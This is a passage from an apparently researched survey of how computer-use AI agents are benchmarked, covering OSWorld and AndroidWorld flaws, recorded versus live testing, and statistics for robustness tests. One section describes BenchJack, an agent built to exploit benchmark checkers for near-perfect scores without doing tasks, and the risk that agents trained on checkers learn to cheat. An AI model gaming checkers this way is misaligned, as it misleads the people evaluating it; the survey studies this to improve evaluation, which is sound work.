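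| Change the background of a code editor | The designers thought it was impossible, but an extension can do it | Right result fails |
| Set two paragraphs to double spacing | The empty line between them can reasonably have either spacing, but the checker accepted only one | Right result may fail |

These faults tend to make an agent look less affected by disturbances than it is. A task that no agent can pass will fail with and without a pop-up, so it adds nothing to the measured drop in performance. A task with a lax checker can pass both times, even if the pop-up led the agent to do the job badly.

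Some instructions are also unclear. One task asks the agent to align the first text box on a slide to the right, which could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it. On some slides, the "first text box" is part of a group. Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed on whether the task was fair. They reason that ambiguity affects at most 28% of tasks because people solved 72% in the original study, but the share could be higher because people can guess right on an ambiguous task. An agent may also guess right on one run and wrong on the next, which makes its results less consistent.

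The audit also found that an OSWorld score partly measures how well an agent uses commands and code. About 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, where the agent types commands, and in another 30% the agent can replace much of the clicking with Python scripts. In one task, for example, the agent must fill every blank cell in a spreadsheet with the value above it, which it can do with a few lines of code instead of the spreadsheet program. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install software packages for this kind of work even though its set-up included no tool for running code.

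If a tester covers the spreadsheet with a pop-up, an agent that edits the file with a script may not need to close the pop-up. This is a real advantage for users, but the result would be little evidence of whether the agent can handle pop-ups, and no evidence of how it would perform in an app that has no files to edit.

Corrections to OSWorld can make its scores hard to compare, because two scores from different months may come from different versions of the test. XLANG Lab says it mostly changed the checkers and left the instructions alone where it could, but Epoch AI found that the July 2025 release had also changed most of the instructions, and that about another 10% had changed since. Researchers who add disturbances to OSWorld should rerun the clean tasks on the same version instead of using a published score as the baseline.

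### High scores without the skill

Wang and colleagues looked for faults that an agent could exploit, rather than ones it might run into by accident. They built BenchJack, in which a coding agent reads a benchmark's code, looks for weaknesses and constructs a way to get the highest possible score without doing the tasks. They ran it on ten popular agent benchmarks, including OSWorld and WebArena (a set of tasks on self-hosted websites). BenchJack found 219 flaws and reached near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks without solving a single task.

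A second coding agent then repaired the benchmarks, and BenchJack attacked them again. After at most three rounds, BenchJack could no longer exploit OSWorld or WebArena. Repairs were much less effective on benchmarks that run the agent and the checker in the same place, because no patch to the code can separate the two.

These findings do not show that published OSWorld scores come from cheating, because BenchJack deliberately looked for exploits, whereas an ordinary agent is trying to complete its task. Epoch AI notes that a model could in principle find OSWorld's answer files online, but knows of no case where this has happened. The risk of cheating is greater for agents trained on the benchmark's own checkers, since training reinforces any behavior that raises the score.

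A much simpler program can also score well. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recorded successful runs by a leading model and wrote a script that repeats the same clicks and keystrokes without ever looking at the screen. They compared it with the model on OSWorld, on a phone benchmark called MobileWorld and on their own benchmark, DigiWorld:

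| Benchmark | Leading model | Blind script |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 70.6% | 71.1% |
| MobileWorld | 32.7% | 41.5% |
| DigiWorld | 45.7% | 6.9% |

The script does well because OSWorld and MobileWorld start each task from the same state every time. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that it succeeds at least once in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The script needs only one success, because the same actions will then work again. A model that solves a task 30% of the time has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts (1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83). With enough attempts, the script could pass every task the model can solve at all.

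D'Oro and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks largely measure whether an agent knows the right sequence of actions. Their experiment doesn't fully support this, since the model they copied had to find those sequences by working through the screens. They did show that one can't tell from the score whether an agent reads the screen or has memorized the route, which is a serious problem for a public set of tasks that developers may have trained on.

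DigiWorld avoids this by changing the starting state. It has 15 purpose-built phone apps and varies the stored data, the colors and layout, the opening screen and the details of the task, which gives over 3.2 million combinations. Random changes can make a task impossible or complete it in advance, so DigiWorld checks every combination beforehand. For a task that involves sending money, for example, the account must contain enough. It also runs the checker on the starting state and discards any version that already passes. AndroidWorld's random parameters offer some of the same protection, because a script that always types the same phone number fails when the task uses a different one.

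A pop-up at an unexpected moment would also break most of these scripts. A blind script is therefore a simple control for a robustness test. If it still passes a task after the tester adds a disturbance, the disturbance did not interfere with the task.

Another approach is to audit the scores after a benchmark has been run. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that uses the saved run, the checking code and repeated runs to test whether recorded passes are valid. It is meant to catch, for example, a pass that the benchmark's own checker doesn't reproduce.

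### What a live benchmark costs

Im and colleagues counted 17,458 lines of code to check AndroidWorld's 116 tasks, or about 150 lines per task. Whoever writes this code has to know how each app stores its data. Building OSWorld took nine computer science students more than three months and about 1,800 hours, or nearly five hours per task, not counting the 2025 repairs. XLANG Lab concluded that reliable scoring takes more human work than it had expected.

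Live runs are also slow, but using more computers can solve that. A full OSWorld run used to take over ten hours, and XLANG Lab cut it to minutes by running up to 50 virtual machines at once. Adding machines can't speed up the writing of checkers.

These difficulties affect which apps a benchmark includes. For AndroidWorld, Rawles and colleagues chose only open-source apps and apps that come with Android, all of which need no login and keep their data on the phone. This made the tests repeatable but ruled out most apps for shopping, banking or booking hotels. Im and colleagues found that AndroidWorld's screens have 22.7% fewer elements than those in the three other datasets they used, and they argue that such apps don't represent the ones people use every day well.

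Rawles and colleagues say that open-source apps are often harder for agents because they are less polished and offer fewer shortcuts. In one note-taking app, their agent kept searching for a "delete all" button that didn't exist instead of deleting the notes one by one. A screen with few elements can still make the right button easier to find, even if missing shortcuts make the task longer. For testing robustness, the bigger drawback is probably that an offline notes app is unlikely to show advertisements, login pages or special offers, which are among the most common obstacles for agents.

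### Real websites and replicas

WebVoyager tests agents on real sites such as Booking.com and Google Flights. The agents see the same pages as a human visitor, with current prices and real delays. But the sites can change at any time, and companies often show different versions of a page to different visitors to see which works better. If one agent scores higher in March than another did in January, the sites may have become easier.

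OSWorld's maintainers have documented how this happens. About 10% of its tasks depend on live data from the web, according to Epoch AI. D'Oro and colleagues nevertheless rate OSWorld as fully self-contained, which is true of its desktop programs but not of these tasks. XLANG Lab found that

- speedtest.net had removed the export button that one task needed
- the car rental site Budget.com had added a captcha
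- NBA.com blocked visitors from some regions
- reservation tasks had become impossible because nothing was available on the required dates

The checkers broke as well. One looked for elements at exact positions in the code of a TripAdvisor page, so any redesign would make the task unsolvable. XLANG Lab rewrote many checkers to look at the page's URL instead, which changes less often. It also routed some traffic through other servers to avoid blocks, and replaced the ticket site SeatGeek with a similar one that was easier to access.

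REAL-bench instead uses replicas of well-known sites, including Airbnb, Amazon and Gmail, that behave the same way in every run. An agent can book a room without spending anyone's money, and the benchmark can then reset the site. Because the benchmark controls the site's data, a program can check a booking or an order by comparing the data before and after the run. Only tasks that ask for information need a language model as judge. OSWorld's successor also uses copies that the testers control, with 31 self-hosted websites according to Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0*.

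A replica of a website contains only what its designers put in, so an agent never has to deal with a cookie notice, captcha or "only one room left" banner that they left out. The replica also doesn't change when the real site does. This stability matters more than realism when comparing two agents, or the same agent with and without a disturbance, because the tester can add the cookie notice deliberately and show it to every agent at the same moment. Someone still has to look at real sites to find out which disturbances occur and how often.

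Even tests on a frozen copy aren't perfectly repeatable. XLANG Lab noticed that OSWorld scores depended partly on the speed of the computer running the test. On some cloud machines, LibreOffice took a minute to open for the first time, and an agent with a limited number of steps could use up several waiting.

### Live but clean

A live environment doesn't necessarily test robustness. By default, AndroidWorld and OSWorld don't inject interruptions, such as battery warnings or update prompts, while the agent works. Chen and colleagues call AndroidWorld "anomaly-free" and built D-GARA partly for that reason.

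Some disturbances enter live tests by accident. Xie and colleagues noticed early on that agents coped badly with unexpected windows. The captchas on OSWorld's live sites are also obstacles an agent would face in everyday use, but XLANG Lab treated them as faults and removed what it could. That was the right decision for a benchmark of ability, since a captcha that appears for one agent and not for another makes the comparison unfair.

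AndroidWorld has an optional setting that delays each screenshot until the screen stops changing. This prevents an agent from failing because it saw a half-drawn menu. It also hides slow pages and brief messages from the agent, so anyone testing how agents handle delays has to check that setting first.

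## The same agents scored on recordings and in live environments

If an agent completes 20% of the tasks in a recorded-screen test and 40% in a live one, the testing method may explain the difference, or the live tasks may be easier. A few research groups have largely separated these explanations by testing the same agents both ways on the same or very similar tasks. They found that strict scoring on recordings usually underestimates agents' abilities. It is much less certain whether recordings rank agents in the right order.

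### One agent, four scores

Im and colleagues tested M3A, a phone agent that comes with AndroidWorld, using GPT-4.1. They scored it in four ways on 105 AndroidWorld tasks and averaged the results of three runs. Simple tasks have an average of at most 25 elements per screen, and complex tasks have more than 40.

| Scoring method | Simple (43 tasks) | Moderate (46) | Complex (16) | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
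| Single-path recording | 20.93% | 6.5% | 29.16% | 16.18% |
| Recording with several accepted actions | 41.86% | 21.73% | 47.91% | 33.97% |
| Live, with AndroidWorld's checkers | 44.57% | 23.18% | 14.58% | 30.63% |
| Live, with human judges | 46.51% | 24.39% | 17.36% | 32.27% |

Accepting several actions doubled the recorded score and brought it within two points of the score from human judges. The change mattered most for long tasks. On the 29 tasks with twelve or more steps, the agent never matched a single recorded path from start to finish, but the judges found that it completed about 25% of them live.

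Im and colleagues report agreement with human judges of 50.15% for the single-path recording, 94.72% for the improved recording and 94.90% for the live checkers. These figures match how close each test's overall pass rate was to the judges'. The single-path recording passed 16.18% of runs, about half the 32.27% that the judges passed. The figures can't be the share of runs on which the test and the judges gave the same verdict, because with those pass rates the single-path recording and the judges could disagree on at most 48.45% of runs. They must therefore have agreed on at least 51.55%, which is more than the reported 50.15%. The 94.90% for AndroidWorld's checkers likewise means that the totals were about 5% apart, and doesn't measure how often the checkers were right about an individual run.

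The total score on a recording can be close to the judges' total because errors in opposite directions cancel out. On the 16 complex tasks, the agent passed 23 of 48 runs on the improved recording, while the judges passed it in about eight. On simple and moderate tasks, the recording was slightly too strict. If the recording had matched the judges on the complex tasks, the agent's overall score on it would have been about 29% instead of 34%.

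Im and colleagues attribute the overestimate to the recording always returning the agent to the annotator's shorter route. Crowded screens have more valid actions, so the agent more often picks one that would have led to a longer route on a live phone.

This is probably only part of the explanation, because the single-path recording accepts no detours and still overestimated success on the complex tasks. Seeing a history of correct actions may have helped the agent choose the next one, or the result may be partly chance, because there are only 16 tasks. Either way, the result is an exception to Sager and colleagues' claim that task success on a recording is a lower bound on the true rate.

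### Higher scores on live websites and apps

Sager and colleagues support that claim with a web agent that succeeded on 12% of tasks on recordings and 36% on live websites. The original paper, *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (2024), reports slightly different numbers and a larger gap. It introduces SeeAct, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4V, and compares it with other agents on 90 tasks from Mind2Web. In the live test, a person watched the agent, blocked harmful actions such as placing an order, and decided whether it had completed the task.

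| Agent | Recorded, no errors allowed | Recorded, one error allowed | Live websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-XL, trained on demonstrations | 4.4% | 24.4% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4, text only | 1.1% | 12.2% | 13.3% |
| SeeAct | 3.3% | 12.2% | 37.8% |
| SeeAct, with a person doing the grounding | 13.3% | 27.8% | 51.1% |

The survey's 12% is the score with one error allowed. Under the strict rule, SeeAct completed 3 tasks on recordings and 34 on live websites. The recorded and live tasks were not exactly the same, because the researchers rewrote tasks with outdated dates and replaced those that website changes had made impossible. These changes are unlikely to explain such a large rise.

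The agents' ranking also changed. FLAN-T5-XL, a smaller language model trained on recorded demonstrations, completed twice as many recorded tasks as SeeAct when one error was allowed. On live websites, where any working route counted, SeeAct completed four times as many tasks as FLAN-T5-XL. FLAN-T5-XL's training had given it practice in predicting an annotator's next action, which is what a recorded-screen test measures. Both models are now very old, but the same problem could arise with any agent trained on recordings similar to the test.

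*UItron* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports smaller differences in the same direction on popular Chinese phone apps. UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed 29.3% of recorded tasks and 38.9% of live ones. The researchers' own agents, UItron-7B and UItron-72B, completed 40.5% and 47.4% of recorded tasks, and 44.4% and 54.1% of live ones. Zeng and colleagues attribute the higher live scores to the agents' chance to go back and correct mistakes.

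Their comparison doesn't isolate that effect. They recorded 109 tasks but kept only 86 for the live test, partly because of problems with automatic logins. If UI-TARS had failed all 23 dropped tasks on the recordings, its recorded score on the remaining 86 would have been about 37%, almost the same as its live score. GPT-4o judged the live runs, while the recorded test required an exact match at every step. The UItron models in the live test had also gone through an extra stage of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), so only UI-TARS was identical in both tests.

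### Letting the agent keep its own history

In ordinary replay, the agent sees a history of the annotator's actions instead of its own. This is a handicap when a task depends on something the agent noticed earlier. In one AndroidWorld task, the agent has to open a picture of a receipt and copy the transactions into a file in another app. An agent that writes down the amounts while looking at the receipt needs those notes several screens later, but the replayed history may leave them out.

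A semi-online test still uses recorded screens but lets the agent keep some or all of its own output. *UI-S1* (Lu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) builds one from AndroidControl's recorded phone tasks. The agent sees its own earlier actions and reasoning, and the task ends as soon as an action doesn't match the recording. The paper measures how much of each task the agent completes before that point and how many tasks it completes in full.

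The combined score closely tracks success on AndroidWorld, with a reported R² of 0.934. R² is 1 if a straight line predicts one score from the other perfectly and 0 if it is no help. Ordinary step accuracy tracks AndroidWorld success less closely, with an R² of 0.470 on AndroidControl and 0.398 on GUI Odyssey, both collections of phone recordings.

The 0.934 must come from a narrower selection of models or a different kind of fit. The paper lists both a semi-online and an AndroidWorld score for eleven entries, and a straight line through all of them gives an R² of only about 0.57. For the nine entries that also have step accuracy on AndroidControl, R² is about 0.71 for the semi-online score and 0.50 for step accuracy. The semi-online score is still the better predictor of AndroidWorld scores, but by a much smaller margin. Five of the nine are versions of the same model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and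 the researchers trained two of those with a semi-online method much like the test.

The training experiments are more convincing than the correlation, because all the versions start from the same model. Reinforcement learning with ordinary replayed histories raised step accuracy on AndroidControl from 52.7% to 59.0%, but raised AndroidWorld success only from 14.9% to 15.7%, a difference of about one task. When the model trained with its own history instead, step accuracy reached 66.8% and AndroidWorld success doubled to 30.4%. Someone who saw only the recorded scores would have expected training with replayed histories to help in live use too.

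### Six models in a different order

*Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a semi-online test that continues after the agent makes a mistake. If the agent's action matches the recording, the test adds the action and the reasoning behind it to the history. Otherwise, it adds the recorded action instead. Either way, the agent then sees the next recorded screen.

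They compared this test with ordinary replay and with live results for six models. The first two columns below show average step accuracy on recorded phone tasks, and the last shows task success on AndroidWorld:

| Model | Ordinary replay | Semi-online | Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 56.68% | 55.93% | 13.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 60.39% | 62.84% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 54.52% | 57.66% | 52.0% |
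| UI-Venus-Navi-72B | 74.09% | 76.16% | 65.9% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 65.49% | 67.37% | 66.4% |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 70.95% | 71.66% | 67.0% |

Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored slightly higher than Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking in ordinary replay but completed only a quarter as many live tasks, so a developer choosing between them by replay score would have picked the agent that did much worse live.

The reversal may occur because the "Thinking" model reasons in writing before it acts. Qu and colleagues found that such reasoning leads models to try a wider range of actions, which lowers accuracy on a single attempt but improves the chance that at least one of eight attempts is correct. That could help on a live phone, where the agent can often try again. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

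They compared the orders using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation with live success was 0.66 for ordinary step accuracy and 0.77 for semi-online step accuracy. With six models, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so either result could be due to chance.

The advantage of the semi-online test is even less certain, because it depends on a single pair of models. The semi-online ranking differs from that of ordinary replay only in placing Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking above Qwen2.5-VL-3B, as the live test does. But the paper gives two semi-online scores for Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, 57.66% in this comparison and 54.84% in an earlier table. With the lower score, Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking falls below Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and both correlations are 0.66.

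The other columns may also be unreliable. In the paper's main results, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and UI-TARS-2B have identical scores in five of six test settings, which looks like a copying error. It is unclear whether this affects the 56.68%. The top three live scores are within 1.1 points of each other, or about one AndroidWorld task, so their order means very little.

The live scores may not all come from the same set-up either. *UI-Mem* (2026) attributes the same 66.4% for GUI-Owl-7B to the model's developers, which suggests that Qu and colleagues took at least some live scores from other papers. The set-up can affect scores considerably. *GUI-Libra* (2026), which allowed 20 steps per task, lists 7.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 39.1% for Qwen3-VL-8B, six to nine points lower than in the table above.

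A convincing test of whether scores on recordings predict live rankings would need many more models, all run live with the same prompt and step limit. Qu and colleagues describe their method as an approximation at the level of single steps, not a substitute for live testing.

### Choosing a method for the decision

Recorded screens work well for debugging one component of an agent. *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* compared several grounding methods on 30 recorded tasks. GPT-4V got 20.3% of steps right when it had to identify a numbered box on the screenshot, 39.1% when it could choose from a written list of elements, and 61.9% when a person located the element it described. These results pointed to grounding as a major weakness. The live test confirmed this, with SeeAct's success rate rising from 37.8% to 51.1% when a person did the grounding.

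An improvement on recordings still needs to be checked in a live environment before anyone relies on it. Lu and colleagues trained a model on replayed histories, and it got better at matching annotators but hardly any better at completing tasks.

For ranking models, recordings are most useful for making a shortlist. In Qu and colleagues' table, the three models with the highest recorded scores also had the three highest live scores, but in a different order. Zeng and colleagues found the same order for their three agents in both tests. But close recorded scores can hide large differences in live performance. Lu and colleagues list a step accuracy on AndroidControl of 69.2% for AgentCPM-GUI-8B and 68.2% for their own UI-S1-7B, yet UI-S1-7B completed 34.0% of AndroidWorld tasks and AgentCPM-GUI-8B completed 16.4%. Even a shortlist is risky if only some of the models were trained on recordings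 that resemble the test.

Testers need live runs to estimate how many tasks an agent will complete. MobiBench came close to the human verdict for one agent, but that doesn't show it would for another agent or a different mix of tasks. With more crowded screens, for example, its overall estimate would have been much too high.

A live score also estimates an agent's performance in only one set-up. Lu and colleagues report AndroidWorld scores of 22.0% and 14.9% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the second with their own prompt. Their training method improved the model by 12 points over the first score, or 19 over the second. Sager and colleagues recommend reporting live success alongside step accuracy where possible, with the date of the live test and a full description of how it was run.

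*How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) argues that the success rate can't distinguish a stable run from an unstable one that happened to succeed. An agent that opens the wrong hotel booking twice and recovers just before the step limit gets full credit, but it is much more likely to fail if a pop-up uses up another two steps.

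## Running a paired test: repetitions, metrics and statistics

A paired test runs each task several times with a disturbance and several times without it, to tell whether the disturbance or chance caused a failure. The runs without the disturbance show how much the agent's results vary by chance. A drop in performance under the disturbance is evidence of fragility only if it is larger than that variation would produce.

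### The procedure

1. Fix the tasks and the agent's settings, including the model version, prompt, step limit and screen resolution. Fix the disturbance for each task as well. Liu and colleagues give every AndroidWorld task one disturbance and use the same pairs for all models.
2. Run each task several times without the disturbance.
3. Run it equally often with the disturbance, on the same machines and over the same period.
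4. Have people attempt the disturbed tasks within the agent's step limit, and repair or remove any they can't complete.
5. Compare the results task by task.
6. Report the size of the change and its uncertainty.

The number of clean and disturbed runs has to be equal because an agent with more attempts has more chances to succeed or fail at least once. Mixing the two kinds of run also helps, instead of finishing one set first. OSWorld scores depend partly on the computer's speed, so a tester who moved to a slower machine halfway through could mistake the effect of the slower machine for that of the disturbance.

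For the fourth step, annotators in *RealGUINoise* attempted a sample of the disturbed tasks and completed all of them within the agents' ten-step limit. A sample can still miss a broken task. One warning sign is a disturbance under which agents never succeed, as happened with incoming calls in that benchmark. The agents may be unable to handle calls, or the calls may have made the tasks impossible, and a person has to try those tasks to find out.

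### From success rates to a robustness score

Write *S₀* for the success rate on clean runs and *S₁* for the success rate on disturbed runs. The two simplest measures are:

absolute drop = S₀ − S₁

relative drop = (S₀ − S₁) / S₀

Absolute and relative drops can give very different impressions. In *RealGUINoise*, the Self-Operating Computer agent fell from 85.6% to 71.4%, and the WebVoyager agent fell from 31.3% to 17.9%. The absolute drops are almost the same, at 14.2 and 13.4 points, but the relative drops are 17% and 43%. The absolute drop measures how many more tasks will fail, and the relative drop measures how much of the agent's ability is lost.

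Rabanser and colleagues cap the ratio S₁ / S₀ at 1. The cap removes chance improvements but not chance losses, so an unaffected agent will score slightly below 1 on average. Sun and colleagues define robustness as average success across all disturbances, without subtracting the clean score. That measure can't distinguish an agent that fails because of the disturbances from one that also performs poorly without them.

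The robust success rate (RSR), which Chen and colleagues use for their phone benchmark D-GARA, looks at individual tasks:

RSR = tasks solved both clean and disturbed / tasks solved clean

Two further measures describe the route the agent takes. Step overhead is the average number of steps on disturbed runs minus the average on clean runs. It can be misleading because an agent that gives up early uses fewer steps. The action difference rate in *RealGUINoise* is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the clean route into the disturbed one, divided by the length of the clean route. It averaged 0.81 even when the agent succeeded in both runs.

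Two clean runs can also take different routes, so the effect may be smaller than it sounds. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents repeating an identical task tend to choose similar types of action but in a different order. Interpreting the 0.81 would require the same measure for pairs of clean runs.

### Best of three or three out of three

For a task that an agent solves with probability *p* on each independent run:

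Pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Pass^k = pᵏ

Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in *k* runs, and Pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. Suppose a disturbance lowers *p* from 0.8 to 0.5:

| Measure | Clean | Disturbed | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single run | 0.8 | 0.5 | 37.5% |
| Pass@3 | 0.992 | 0.875 | 11.8% |
| Pass^3 | 0.512 | 0.125 | 75.6% |

The agent now fails half the time, but best-of-three scoring makes it seem to cope well with the change. Requiring three successes in a row makes the same change look as if it ruined the agent's performance.

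*RealGUINoise* scores its agents by Pass@3 and justifies this with a pilot study in which three runs were consistently enough to capture the agents' successes on clean tasks. Three attempts can therefore show what an agent can do, but a robustness test must also measure how often a disturbance stops it. The benchmark's performance drops are therefore probably smaller than those a user would see on a single attempt.

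Pass@k is appropriate when it is easy to retry and to check the result, as with a web search. For the hotel booking, where a failed attempt might cancel the wrong night, Pass^k is closer to what the user cares about. Pass^k also has other names. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026), which tests agents on OSWorld-Verified, reports it as "All-Pass@4", the share of tasks solved in all four runs.

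In practice, *p* is unknown, and testers have to estimate both measures from a limited number of runs. If *c* of *n* runs succeeded, the usual estimates are:

Pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. For a task solved in seven of ten runs, Pass^3 is 35/120, or 0.29. Cubing the success rate of 0.7 would give 0.34, but this method overestimates Pass^3 on average.

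The benchmark's score is the average of these estimates over all tasks. Raising the overall success rate to the power *k* gives a different result, because tasks differ in difficulty. In the study by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, GPT-5 solved 57.6% of OSWorld tasks per run. Cubing that rate gives only 0.19, but the actual Pass^3 was 0.454 because GPT-5 solved some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever.

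### How much agents vary when nothing changes

That study, the most detailed examination of repeated runs by computer-use agents, uses 361 OSWorld tasks. In ten attempts at each task, GPT-5, running in a program called Agent S3, solved 78% of the tasks at least once and 36% every time, so its results were mixed on about 42%. On those tasks, a comparison of one clean run with one disturbed run could easily favor either one.

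Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues first tested whether the variation came from random sampling, the process by which a language model picks each word from several likely ones. They turned sampling off for three smaller models and made sure that other requests on the same server couldn't affect the output. In a further variant, the agent also had to follow one written plan on every run. The table shows Pass^3:

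| Model | Normal sampling | No sampling | No sampling, fixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.222 | 0.166 | 0.219 |
| OpenCUA | 0.125 | 0.180 | 0.188 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 0.152 | 0.205 | 0.169 |

Turning sampling off helped two models and hurt the third, but it didn't make any of them consistent. Without sampling, Qwen solved 29.3% of tasks on an average run, but only 16.6% of tasks in all three runs. The remaining variation presumably came from the environment. For example, a window might have opened slightly later and given the model a different screenshot.

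Ordinary servers add variation of their own. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that results still varied at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. In one example, two runs were identical for 93 tokens (words or parts of words), then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". They searched different places, and only one fixed the bug. Repeated runs are therefore still necessary at temperature 0.

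The next two experiments changed the desktop's appearance and the instructions. These are the Pass^3 scores for three stronger models:

| Model | Original | Cosmetic changes | Clarified instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.454 | 0.416 | 0.576 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.612 | 0.557 | 0.673 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.357 | 0.355 | 0.382 |

The test of cosmetic changes used two altered desktops with different icons, cursor sizes, dock positions and time zones. One also had new wallpaper. Only Claude's drop was statistically significant. The test probably understates the effect, because the "disturbed" set combines one run on each altered desktop with one of the original clean runs. Claude's average success rate fell from 70.2% to 67.5% in this mixed set. If the reused run was typical, the two altered runs averaged about 66%, a drop of about four points instead of 2.7.

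Clarifying the instructions had a larger effect. Some were ambiguous. For example, "Make Times New Roman the default Font" could refer to one document or to all future ones. GPT-5 rewrote each instruction after reading the checker's code, and people corrected 25 rewrites that had made a task impossible or trivial.

Some of the improvement came from changes other than removing ambiguity. One original instruction asked for five addresses, but the checker accepted only three, so the rewrite repaired a faulty task. Another rewrite supplied the web address of a researcher's profile, which the agent previously had to find. The paper's counts of changed tasks imply a slightly lower original score for GPT-5, about 0.443. With that figure, its gain from clarification would be a little larger and its loss from cosmetic changes a little smaller.

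For some agents, feedback after a failure helped even more than clearer instructions. In another experiment, a simulated user explained what was wrong and let the agent retry up to five times. Kimi's Pass^3 rose to 0.634 with these explanations, compared with 0.496 when it learned only that it had failed. The simulated user knew what the checker required, so its feedback was more precise than real users would usually give.

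The researchers also gave agents a plan based on their earlier runs of the same task. Two rounds of this, starting from the clarified instructions, raised GPT-5's Pass^3 from 0.576 to 0.651 and Kimi's from 0.382 to 0.424, but Claude's fell from 0.673 to 0.662. They suspect that Claude's tendency to solve tasks with code caused the drop, because the program that wrote the feedback could not detect all the changes the code made.

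Newer models have the same problem in other kinds of work. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each of a set of research and customer-service tasks. They measure consistency as the average over tasks of

(2p − 1)²

where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. The value is 1 if an agent always succeeds or always fails at a task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Consistency was modest for all 15 models. An agent that fails at everything would get a perfect score, so this measure is useful only alongside the success rate.

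These results mean that unclear and faulty tasks should be fixed before any disturbance is added in a robustness test, because such tasks increase chance variation and make a real effect harder to detect.

### Deciding whether a drop is real

McNemar's test compares two conditions on the same tasks. It ignores tasks with the same result in both and looks only at those that changed. Call a task "lost" if the agent solved it clean and failed it disturbed, and "gained" if the reverse happened. If the disturbance has no effect, losses and gains are equally likely, like heads and tails. The test statistic is:

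χ² = (lost − gained)² / (lost + gained)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, which means chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 5% of the time.

Chen and colleagues don't report this test for D-GARA, but one can calculate it from their published rates. GPT-4o solved 69.08% of the 152 tasks without interruptions, which is 105 tasks, and 60.53% with them, which is 92. Its RSR of 66.67% means that it solved 70 of the 105 in both conditions. The same calculation works for Gemini 2.5 Flash:

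| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Solved clean | 105 | 122 |
| Solved with interruptions | 92 | 104 |
| Solved in both | 70 | 90 |
| Lost | 35 | 32 |
| Gained | 22 | 14 |
| McNemar's χ² | 2.96 | 7.04 |
| Change in success rate | −8.6 points | −11.8 points |
| 95% confidence interval | −18 to +1 points | −20 to −3 points |

For GPT-4o, χ² is (35 − 22)² / 57 = 2.96, which is below 3.84. Interruptions may well have hurt its performance, but this experiment can't rule out that the drop was due to chance. Gemini's drop is significant. The confidence intervals are consistent with both results and also show that the true effect on either agent could be very small or close to 20 points.

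To use McNemar's test with several runs per condition, researchers have to define when a task counts as solved. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues count it only if all runs succeed. The test then misses a drop from two successes in three runs to none, because the task counts as unsolved both times. They therefore also use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the changes in each task's number of successes by size and checks whether increases or decreases dominate. With clarified instructions, Kimi consistently solved a net nine more tasks, which was not a statistically significant gain, but its increase in successes per task was significant.

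A paper that tests many agents or disturbances will find some "significant" drops by chance. If none of the 42 disturbances in *RealGUINoise* had any effect, testing each one at the 5% level would still produce about two false alarms on average.

The Holm correction reduces this risk by requiring stronger evidence when there are more comparisons. *Decision-Centric Research* (2026) applied it to 30 comparisons between its decision model for scientific agents and another model. Of these, 28 were significant before the correction and 26 after it. In D-GARA, UI-TARS-1.5-72B fell from 77 solved tasks to 60. This drop gives a χ² of 4.59, which is significant on its own but not after a Holm correction for the five agents in the experiment.

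### Ordinary variation inside the RSR

With interruptions, GPT-4o failed a third of the tasks it had solved without them (an RSR of 66.67%), but it also solved 22 of the 47 tasks it had failed without them. An app crash might occasionally free a stuck agent, but battery warnings and permission dialogs are unlikely to help often. Most of these gains are probably ordinary variation between runs, and if so, many of the losses are too.

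Chen and colleagues mention no repeated runs, and the rates used here all correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 152, which is consistent with one run per condition. An RSR based on single runs counts the tasks an agent fails only under the disturbance, but not the tasks it solves only under the disturbance. Suppose an agent solves each task 70% of the time and the disturbance has no effect. It will solve about 70% of the tasks from its first run again on the second, so its RSR will be about 70% even though it is perfectly robust.

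More generally, if nothing changes between two runs, the expected RSR is about

Pass^2 / Pass^1

where Pass^1 is the ordinary success rate. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues report Pass^1 and Pass^3 for three clean runs, which is enough to work out a range for Pass^2. With no disturbance at all, the expected RSR would be 87% to 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 79% to 89% for GPT-5 and 70% to 85% for Kimi K2.5. Kimi would look the most fragile of the three simply because it is the least consistent.

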